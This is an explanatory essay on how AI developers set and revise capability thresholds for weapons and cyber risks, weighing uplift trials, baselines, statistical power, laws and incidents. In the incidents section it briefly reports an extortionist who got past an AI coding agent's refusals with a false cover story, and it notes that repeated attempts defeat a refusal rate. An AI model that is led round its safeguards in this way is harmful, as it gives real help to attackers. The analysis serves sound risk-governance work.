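# What evidence justifies changing an AI capability threshold

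## What is a capability threshold, and what must a revision show?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in writing, at which an AI developer says stronger safeguards are needed. The usual example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) publish thresholds in their safety policies, along with the protections they intend to have in place once a model reaches them. Developers write thresholds down to decide, before a finished product is awaiting release, how much ability is too much to release without protections.

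Anthropic published its policy first, in September 2023. That version paired levels of capability with required protections, and the company promised to pause if it could not build the protections in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Other developers followed. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve companies whose policies include a procedure for updating them in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some companies update their policies often. Anthropic's reached its ninth version in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's policy page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, lists four versions since May 2024.

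The developer sets the threshold, tests its own models against it, and can revise it. A threshold is therefore only as firm as the developer's standards for changing it. A revision can loosen the threshold by raising it, so that a model may be more capable before safeguards are required, or tighten it by lowering it.

### The line, the safeguards, the tests and the risk left over

The three companies draw their basic line for biological and chemical weapons in roughly the same place. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, a model crosses the line if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as science undergraduates, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. "High" covers abilities that significantly increase the risk from an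 existing route to severe harm, which in biology means meaningfully helping a novice create a known threat. "Critical" covers abilities that open a new kind of route, such as helping an expert develop a novel agent as dangerous as the worst known ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its lines Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale.

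A model's help is measured as uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than without it. The baseline is the set of tools that person is assumed to have anyway. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic, in a separate threshold for novel weapons, suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The baseline is part of the threshold. A developer that moved its baseline from 2021 to 2026 would loosen the threshold considerably, even if it kept the wording about weapons the same, because much of the help a new model gives would already count as available.

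When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer is expected to apply the required safeguards. For its basic weapons threshold, Anthropic promises at least its ASL-3 safeguards: classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controlled exemptions for trusted users, bounties for people who find ways round the classifiers, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a thief could run without any filter. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each threshold, on a scale from the research organisation RAND, and asks for a safety case, a written argument that the danger has been reduced to an acceptable level. Developers sometimes set a threshold without specifying its safeguards. For Critical cyber ability, OpenAI's policy was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It specified them in the summer of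 2026, when a model called Astra was already in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run while it raised its security requirements.

Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed a threshold, because that would mean giving it to people who intend to kill and measuring the harm, so developers use proxy tests. OpenAI runs automated evaluations, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests a model may have crossed the capability threshold. Its biology evaluations cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or expert probing, check what the automated scores mean. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds slightly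 below the capability threshold to allow for progress between assessments. Anthropic dropped prespecified tests in October 2024 and now asks for an argument based on all the evidence, on the grounds that fixed tests can miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warrants.

The Astra case shows how much a test can differ from the threshold it is used to assess. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restates the Critical cyber threshold, which a model crosses if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human involvement, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers during training, so it built a new set of 20 recent flaws in V8, a browser component that runs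 web pages' code, and Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both. OpenAI judged the model Critical based on all these results, which still required deciding that one browser and one operating system could represent "many" critical systems. This was a finding about the model's capability rather than a revision, because the threshold's wording did not change.

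The distinction matters because a developer can weaken its practice by changing only its tests. If it raises the score that triggers an alert, safeguards arrive later even though the wording of the capability threshold stays the same. There can be good reasons to do this. Google DeepMind openly provides for updating an alert threshold when a model has reached it but remains far from the capability threshold and the risks remain acceptable. The reasons for such a change deserve the same scrutiny as the reasons for changing the capability threshold itself.

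Residual risk is the danger that remains once safeguards are counted. Anthropic has committed to analysing it, threat by threat, in regular risk reports. OpenAI also assesses it in its safeguards reports, and Google DeepMind does so in its pre-release reviews. A capability threshold, by contrast, concerns the danger before safeguards. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A model well over the threshold can therefore have a small residual risk if its safeguards are good, so a small residual risk does not show that the model is below the threshold.

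### Why the lines move

Companies wrote the early thresholds for models that did not yet exist and harms that had not yet happened. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic changed that threshold to a "checkpoint" that would only prompt further evaluation. It explained that it had wanted "some threshold" in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer believed the ability, at the level first considered, called for the stronger safeguards. If that account is right, the original threshold was a placeholder, and keeping it would have meant directing effort at the wrong danger.

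Many later changes have the same origin. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit its new definition of severe harm. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. Google DeepMind labels its threshold for harmful manipulation "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. It also tightened its framework in version 3.1, adding a tier of lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic (2026) announced the full rewrite of its policy that February, citing more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In August 2026, after a security incident and the first signs of Astra's abilities, OpenAI said its approach would have to go beyond its current framework.

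So a policy should allow revision. A developer can make two errors here, and guarding against one raises the risk of the other. It can keep a mistaken threshold out of loyalty to the text, which either leaves a danger uncovered or spends money and research time guarding against a danger that does not exist. It can also move a sound threshold because it has become inconvenient. The two errors are seldom equally harmful, and they are hard to tell apart from outside, because a developer that finds its threshold inconvenient can usually also point to something it has learned.

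Anthropic comes close to naming the second error. It publishes a list of goals for better protections, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and writes that it will try not to make them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". That commitment covers the roadmap, but changes to the policy, including its thresholds, follow a separate procedure. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, the board approves it after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission, and the company publishes the new text and records the differences. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, drawing on research, evaluation results and its own record of adherence. These rules cover who decides and what they consider, but not how much evidence is enough to justify a change. To answer that, we first need to know what a threshold depends on.

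### What a line depends on

Take a model with capability c. Let p(c) be the chance, per year, that the model leads to a catastrophe if its developer releases it without the safeguards. Let H be the harm the catastrophe would do, in money, with some value put on lives. Let e be the share of that expected harm the safeguards would prevent, and K what they cost per year, including the legitimate work they obstruct. Without safeguards the expected harm is p(c) × H a year. Safeguards remove a fraction e of it. They are worth having, and so are due, when

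p(c) × H × e > K.

The line sits at the capability where the two sides are equal, which is where p(c) = K / (H × e).

Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million a year, the catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, and the safeguards would prevent 80% of it. Then H × e is $80 billion, and $50 million divided by $80 billion is 1 in 1,600. The safeguards are justified once releasing the model without them would carry more than a 1 in 1,600 chance of catastrophe per year. At that point, the expected harm without safeguards is $62.5 million a year. The safeguards prevent $50 million of it, equal to their cost, and the remaining $12.5 million is the residual risk.

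None of these numbers comes from a developer, but the $100 billion harm is realistic in scale. It is a little below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage.

Three of the four quantities, H, e and K, set the probability at which safeguards are due. If the harm would be $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, that probability falls from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 16,000, and the developer must act much sooner. If the safeguards cost twice as much, or work half as well, it rises from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 800. Evidence about p leaves this probability unchanged but affects the level of ability at which a model reaches it. For example, if an experiment shows that a certain skill helps attackers less than feared, a model can have more of that skill before it reaches the same probability.

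How far a revised estimate moves the threshold depends on how steeply the danger rises with capability. If each step up in capability doubles p, then halving the estimate of p at every level or doubling K moves the threshold up one step. A tenfold increase in H moves it down by a little over three steps. Quite large errors in the other terms matter little when the danger rises steeply, but a modest error can misplace the threshold by several generations of models if the danger rises slowly.

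A revision must therefore show that at least one of the four quantities differs from what the developer believed when it set the threshold, and that the difference is large enough to account for the size of the change. If some protections are already in place, e and K refer only to what further protections would add. The usual kinds of evidence bear on different quantities.

| Evidence | What it changes |
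|---|---|
| An uplift study, comparing people who have the model with people who do not | p, at the level of ability tested |
| Incidents, or a stretch of time without any | p; also H, if an incident reveals how far damage spreads |
| A better threat model, meaning an account of who could cause the harm and which step the model makes easier | p; sometimes H |
| Tests of the safeguards, and records of what they cost | e and K |
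| A competitor's release of an equally able model with weaker protection | The part of p that this model adds; e, if attackers can simply go elsewhere |
| A new model's score on a capability test | Nothing in the formula: it places the model, not the line |
| A planned launch date | Nothing |

The last row excludes from K the sales a developer loses while a model waits for its safeguards. If a model is ready in March and its safeguards in June, the three months of lost sales are the cost of not having prepared the safeguards, whereas K is the cost of having them. If a developer could count those sales, its threshold would rise every time a capable model was ready before its safeguards, which is the situation the threshold exists for, and it would constrain the developer only when complying cost nothing. Delay can also harm other people, such as defenders of computer networks who have to wait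 for a tool they need, and that harm does belong in K. The developer would have to show the harm, which would be the same whatever release date it had planned.

The developer bears nearly all of K, while H falls mostly on strangers. Suppose a company expects to suffer 1% of the harm in the example, through lawsuits and lost reputation. If it weighs only its own losses, it will find safeguards worthwhile only once the yearly chance of that harm reaches 1 in 16, a hundred times the figure for society as a whole. This can bias how the company reads ambiguous evidence, even if everyone there is honest.

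### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

The figure of 1 in 1,600 is an example of what Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung call a risk threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold defines how much risk is too much, whereas a capability threshold defines how much ability is too much. Their example is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because risk is what people care about, but much harder to apply, because risk estimates are unreliable. They recommend that a company first decide what risk is tolerable, then use that limit to help set its capability thresholds by asking what a model would have to be able to do to exceed it. The company should then rely mainly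 on the capability thresholds when it makes decisions about an actual model.

The formula above sets the risk threshold by weighing costs against benefits. A society may instead refuse to let a private company impose a 1 in 1,600 yearly chance of mass death on it, however expensive the safeguards. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the limit. In either case, the capability threshold is derived from a tolerable level of risk. A developer that loosens a capability threshold should therefore be able to say whether it has new evidence that the ability is less dangerous than it thought, or has decided to tolerate more danger.

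In practice outsiders can seldom tell, because the numbers are missing. None of the three weapons thresholds described above gives a probability. Anthropic refers to significant help, OpenAI to significantly increased likelihood, and Google DeepMind to "additional expected harm", which means p × H but has no figure.

There are good reasons for the silence. The value of p depends on how many people will make a serious attempt in a year and how much the model adds to each one's chance of success. With five attempts a year, a model reaches 1 in 1,600 when it adds about 1 in 8,000 to the chance of each. With fifty attempts, the same model is ten times as dangerous. Nobody knows whether five or fifty is closer to the truth, and no practical experiment would be large enough to detect an increase of 1 in 8,000 directly, so developers measure success at some intermediate task and use that to estimate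 the chance of the outcome. The model's abilities are also uncertain. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to use it.

H is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so widely. If nine attacks in ten would do $10 billion of damage and the tenth would do $910 billion, the average is $100 billion, and almost all of it comes from the rare case. If the rare case is instead two in ten, the average rises to $190 billion. So a disagreement about the worst outcomes, on which there are hardly any data, can nearly double H and nearly halve the probability at which safeguards are due. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, and the worse events may account for most of the expected harm.

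The safeguards are easier to measure because they already exist and the developer runs them. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor. This refusal rate is useful, but it is not e, because an attacker who could keep trying, with the same odds each time, would have a better than 90% chance of getting at least one request through within 26 attempts. How much harm the system prevents depends on whether monitoring catches the attacker before then, and on how useful a single answer is to him.

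It is reasonable to ask anyone proposing a change which term has moved, in which direction, and on what evidence. Both p and H are too uncertain to require a precise calculation every time.

### What the law asks of a developer that changes its framework

Two legal texts now deal with such changes, and both call for reasons. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, and to review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material modification must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not specify what a justification must contain or how strong it must be, so a developer that gives a weak but true reason has probably complied. Giving an untrue reason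 may break the law, because the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, and signing it is one way for a company to show it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think the framework, or their adherence to it, has been materially undermined. Google DeepMind's review clause closely follows this requirement. Signatories must explain how and why the framework changed in a changelog for each update, and give the EU's AI Office access to the new version. The Code also asks that a framework stay at least "state-of-the-art", which gives officials some grounds to object if a company loosens its framework carelessly. Like the Californian statute, the Code sets no standard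 of proof for moving a threshold.

Even the duty to give reasons may not apply to every document that contains a threshold. Anthropic says that its scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, not a statutory one, and that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Rewriting the scaling policy therefore does not automatically change the framework that the statute governs.

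## When does an uplift study justify moving the line?

An uplift study is the most direct evidence about p, the chance that a model leads to a catastrophe, because it measures how much the model helps people. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomly assign each to work with or without the model. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so if their results differ by more than luck would produce, the model is the likely reason. Everyone attempts a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and the researchers decide beforehand what counts as success. They report an estimate of the uplift, often the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, and an interval around it showing which true values fit the data reasonably well.

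An uplift study's result holds for the people, the task and the model it tested. A developer that wants to move a threshold because of that result has to argue that what was found with volunteers working on a stand-in would also hold for attackers working on a weapon.

### Trials in the laboratory and at the desk

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet,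 and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four people with the models did (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

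Most of the other measures favoured the models. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of participants succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a gap just short of conventional statistical significance. The group with the models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the planned ones proved too weak, so chance and analytical choices could have affected the result more, although other versions of the statistical model gave similar estimates.

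Computer-based studies have found much more uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some with up to 13 hours allowed. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models, and 47 with science backgrounds and programming experience worked in only one condition. Access to models multiplied accuracy by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four problem sets where the two could be compared. The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests, because only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, their assignment was not random, and a few participants found some of the questions online. Even half the estimated effect would still be substantial.

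The two results are compatible because explaining a procedure and carrying it out are different skills. Participants in the laboratory trial easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Which study matters more for a threshold depends on what stops a would-be attacker. A fourfold gain on desk-based tasks is alarming if the obstacle is knowing what to do, but the laboratory result matters more if the obstacle is practical laboratory skill. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning skill that is learned through practice and hard to write down. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried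 out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, though a single case shows only that this can happen, not how often.

The laboratory evidence gives them some support, since more than half of the novices with only the internet learned to grow cells. Anthropic had a similar result in a small laboratory study of its own. AI for Less Suffering's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic reports no evidence of uplift, but says that everyone "did surprisingly well", including those without the model. When controls do well, the uplift ratio cannot rise much, so a low ratio can mean that the task was never much of a barrier, which is not reassuring.

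### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic has run trials before releasing models, mostly using written plans. *Human uplift trials* (2025), by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that in the 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial at the six other companies it surveyed. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and as one factor in Anthropic's decision to apply its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic called that decision precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic science training.

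Later trials appear in the system cards, the reports that a developer publishes with a model. These are from the cards that Anthropic issued for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and that Anthropic issued for Mythos 5 that June:

| Trial | With the model | Without any model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: write a full protocol for producing a difficult virus | 12 biologists | 6 | Significantly better protocols than the controls', but none complete |
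| Mythos Preview: plan a biological catastrophe | 10 biologists | None | No plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed |
| Mythos 5: plan an attack with a novel chemical agent | 7 chemists | 3 | Significant uplift over the controls |
| Mythos 5: plan a biological catastrophe | 5 teams of three | None | Teams reported moderate to high uplift; every plan had critical gaps |

A trial with no comparison group cannot estimate uplift. Comparing the participants' plans with a fixed standard is useful for judging a model, but it doesn't show how good the plans would have been without the model. A comparison group of three people is hardly better, since one unusually able or careless chemist could change the group's average a great deal.

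The protocol trial is the most informative of the four. Its graders looked for 18 critical failures, each of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of them, against 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 as the mark of notable capability. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the card, gives average scores of 0.27 for the controls and 0.68 for Mythos Preview working alone with tools. But protocols written with the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures in a previous trial, where people could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Unless Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.5, a difference of one failure between trials is within the noise.

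All the protocol writers had doctoral-level training, whereas Anthropic's basic weapons threshold is about people with roughly an undergraduate science degree. It is unclear which way that difference biases the result. Several of the experts who probed Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may simply miss errors outside their own field. In the chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that users who knew more benefited more from the model. So the uplift measured in one population doesn't reliably predict the uplift in another.

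Anthropic also ran an exercise better suited to its threshold for novel weapons, which depends on whether a model can replace scarce specialists. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outscored all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. If all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, so this is only weak evidence that generalists do better. It does suggest that specialists no longer had a large lead when both groups used the model. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, the specialists scored marginally higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart. Every team in both exercises used the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' lead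 would have been without it.

### Trials of cyber uplift

The cybersecurity studies of early 2026 are weaker evidence of uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice with an AI hacking tool and compared the results with those of 29 people who had entered a competition the year before, but the novice may have been unusually talented. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) recorded how entrants in a live 24-hour contest worked with AI, while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges. All the volunteers had AI, so there was no control group. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many developers' cyber thresholds rest on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are only weakly connected to empirical evidence.

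Human trials may also matter less here. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold concerns what a model can do without human involvement, so the direct test is to have the model attack a realistic target on its own, as OpenAI did with Astra. An uplift study of novices would still be relevant to the lower threshold if the concern is how many more people could mount an attack.

### How much weight a null result can bear

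Whether developers can reasonably treat "no significant difference" as "no difference", and raise a threshold accordingly, depends on the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the controls and 40.4% of the model users to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. They calculate that, at the controls' actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

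Suppose 5% of the controls, or about four people, succeed in a trial with 75 people in each group. At the usual standard of significance, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting uplift only if the model raises success about fourfold, to 20%. If the model doubles success, the trial will miss the effect about four times in five. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 435 people in each group.

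Such a trial will show no significant benefit about 97% of the time if the model gives no help, and about 79% of the time if the model doubles success. A null result is therefore only 1.2 times as likely if the model gives no help as if it doubles success, a ratio called the likelihood ratio. Someone who began with even odds between the two should move to about 55 to 45 in favor of "no help". For no help against a fourfold uplift, the likelihood ratio is about 5, so the same null result is decent evidence that the model is not that helpful.

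The full counts are more informative than the word "insignificant". Four successes against five are about two and a half times as likely if the models made no difference as if they doubled the success rate. This is still weak evidence against a doubling, and the results on the intermediate steps suggest that the models helped.

A trial can find no significant effect and still leave open a risk well over the line, because small gains can matter when the harm is large. In the earlier example, with five serious attempts a year, safeguards became due once a model added about 1 in 8,000 to the chance that each attempt would succeed. The laboratory trial's core result is compatible with models that raise completion by around six percentage points. If, for illustration, one in a hundred attackers who finish the laboratory work went on to cause the catastrophe, those six points would add about 1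 in 1,700 to each attempt's chance of success, nearly five times the amount at which safeguards became due.

The trial can still be useful to someone who wants to loosen a threshold. Hong and colleagues argue that it probably rules out more than a 2.6-fold gain on a typical task, for the models and users tested. A threshold that assumed tenfold uplift at that level of ability would look too strict. The case for loosening depends on the upper end of the interval, which is expensive to bring down when few people succeed. If a model gives no help and 5% of people succeed either way, a trial needs about 890 people per group for the interval to end near 1.5. If half of them succeed, it needs fewer than 50 per group. Researchers can save a lot of money by choosing an easier task, but then they learn less about the hard steps that keep most attackers from succeeding.

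### Fixed and moving baselines

The control group is where a baseline becomes real. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous task without AI, and each year's model raises it:

| Tools available | Chance of success | Uplift over last year's tools | Uplift over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | – | – |
| First model | 6% | 3 times | 3 times |
| Second model | 12% | 2 times | 6 times |
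| Third model | 18% | 1.5 times | 9 times |

When each model is compared with the previous year's tools, the models look less and less dangerous, but a novice using the third is nine times as likely to succeed as a novice with no AI. A developer that moved its baseline forward each year could find "little uplift" indefinitely and never have to add safeguards. Including rivals' models in the baseline has a similar effect and needs its own justification.

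A fixed baseline prevents this, whether the year is 2021, as at OpenAI, or 2023, which Anthropic suggests for novel weapons. The choice of year matters somewhat, because the best models of 2023 could already help a little, and a 2023 baseline doesn't count that help as uplift. Anthropic gives no year for its basic weapons threshold, so the baseline there is unclear.

Fixed baselines become harder to reproduce. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots, email, messaging apps and AI summaries in search results to keep their controls from using AI, but four of the 76 still reported occasional help from it. In a few years it may be difficult to find recruits who are used to working without AI, and controls who struggle without their usual tools would make the model look more helpful than it is. Researchers can guard against this by reporting both groups' success rates as well as the ratio between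 them. An absolute measure, such as the number of critical failures in a protocol, does not depend on what anyone could do in 2023.

### Old models and ambiguous tests

A laboratory trial takes months to run and more months to analyse. The participants at Active Site started in June 2025 with models such as Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and the results came out in February 2026. By April, Anthropic had followed Opus 4 with Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 and was testing Mythos Preview. When Anthropic rewrote its policy that February, it said the laboratory evidence remained ambiguous partly because more powerful models are available by the time a study ends.

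An old null result is close to useless for judging a new model. An old finding of uplift is more useful, since a more capable model will seldom help less. But a threshold describes a level of ability, and a study of last year's model is still evidence of how dangerous that model's level is. If a trial found convincingly that last year's model provides very little uplift, a developer could cite it to raise a threshold set at that level, even after releasing a stronger model, but not to raise the threshold as far as the new model's level.

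Even that evidence weakens with time, because people get better at using models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices working with them, so the novices left much of the available help unused. As users learn, p can rise even if the model's ability stays the same. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

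Researchers can keep a trial more current by adding new models while it is under way. Active Site, for example, gave participants GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 partway through its trial. However, this makes it less clear which level of ability the final figure describes.

Quick automated tests avoid the delay, but their results can be inconclusive. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the tests that are easy to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. On one of these tests, which covers practical virology, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while experts average 0.221. The Active Site researchers had chosen their models partly for high scores on the same test, yet novices using those models completed the core tasks no more often than the controls. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination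 in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but objects that the finding relies on perhaps fewer than ten experts and warns that slow human studies may become outdated. The reviewers want new automated tests of the steps that hold attackers back. Those tests would help if someone first checked, in a trial with people, that high scores go with real success.

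Anthropic cited the zone of ambiguity as one reason for restructuring its policy in 2026, because its own uncertainty was a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act. That may justify changing how a company argues in public, but it doesn't justify moving the threshold, because it isn't evidence about p. A developer in the zone can treat its model as over the threshold while it finds out more, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, without rewording the threshold.

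### Results that would move the line

Suppose a threshold rests on the belief that a model at that level doubles a novice's chance of completing the hardest laboratory step. A trial of such a model, against the same fixed baseline, then finds that it multiplies the chance by 3 to 6. Because p measures only the danger the model adds, and tripling the chance adds twice as much as doubling it, p is twice what the developer believed at the low end of the interval and five times at the high end. If danger doubles with each step of capability, even the low end justifies lowering the threshold by at least one step.

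If the interval instead ran from 0.8 to 1.3, the model would add at most 30% of what the developer assumed, and there would be a case for loosening by more than one step. The developer would still have to show that the participants used the model about as well as a determined attacker would, that the model ran without safeguards, and that it gave no more help with other stages of an attack, such as planning, than with lab work. A finding of uplift also requires a check of the other stages before it justifies tightening, because help with one stage adds little danger if another still stops nearly everyone.

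The core result of the laboratory trial would justify neither change, because its interval, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the assumed doubling. The desk study is a better argument for tightening, but only for a threshold set on the assumption that models add little to what novices can work out from the internet. The trials on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 help place those models relative to Anthropic's thresholds, but they are too small, or lack the controls, to show that the thresholds themselves are wrong.

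This test is harder to apply to a real threshold, because a developer can interpret almost any trial result as consistent with a threshold that has no numbers. A developer could fix this by writing down, before a trial begins, how much uplift its threshold assumes and at which step.

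## What can incidents, and the absence of incidents, show?

A trial with volunteers does not establish how much a model would help real attackers. Incidents involve real attackers, victims and losses, but they have no control group, and investigators often cannot tell which model the attackers used or how much it helped them.

### Completed harms, near misses and attempts

A completed harm can change the estimates of p, the yearly chance of a catastrophe without safeguards, and H, the harm it would do. It proves that someone can carry out every step of a route to harm, and the developer can compare the damage with the H it assumed.

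A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but did not, either through luck or because a safeguard worked. It is evidence about p for the steps that succeeded, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the remaining steps. If a safeguard stopped the event, it is also evidence about e, the share of the harm that safeguards prevent. A near miss provides little evidence about H.

A trend in attempted misuse changes the estimate of how many people try. If five times as many people try, safeguards are needed once the model adds a fifth as much to each attempt's chance of success. But a count of attempts doesn't show how many would succeed, and a rise in petty crime may not mean more people are attempting mass harm.

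### What an incident has to establish

Before changing a threshold in response to an incident, the developer needs to know whether the harm would have happened without the model, how capable the model was, and which safeguards were running.

The case for tightening a threshold comes from harm done by models below it, where the developer had judged safeguards unnecessary. Harm from models above the threshold is already expected. If such a model caused harm without its safeguards, the threshold was right and the developer failed to act on it. If the safeguards were running and failed, they need repair.

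Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from 2025, both of which Anthropic investigated, that differ in what the attackers could have done without AI. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. The espionage campaign was more automated, but a state group can presumably hire skilled hackers and might have done much of the same work more slowly without AI. The lone criminal probably could not have, so the extortion case is better evidence of uplift for people with little skill. He also gave the agent a false cover story, which suggests that any refusals its developer had trained into it were easy to get round.

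### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes effects ranging from outages to compromised systems. The attackers combined automated hacking frameworks with either cheap open models, which anyone can download, or access bought from illegal resellers.

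The best figures come from Japan, where the privacy regulator counts reports of unauthorised access to personal data from businesses outside finance and telecommunications. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the totals, from which the daily rates follow:

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
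| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

Japan had some 670 more reports in the first 16 days of October than the roughly 160 it would have had at September's pace. It is unclear how many of the extra reports AI accounts for. Xinhua does not mention AI, while *Double Trouble* (2026), by the news site Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. The figures also count reports rather than attacks, and a single flaw in widely used software can produce dozens of reports at once.

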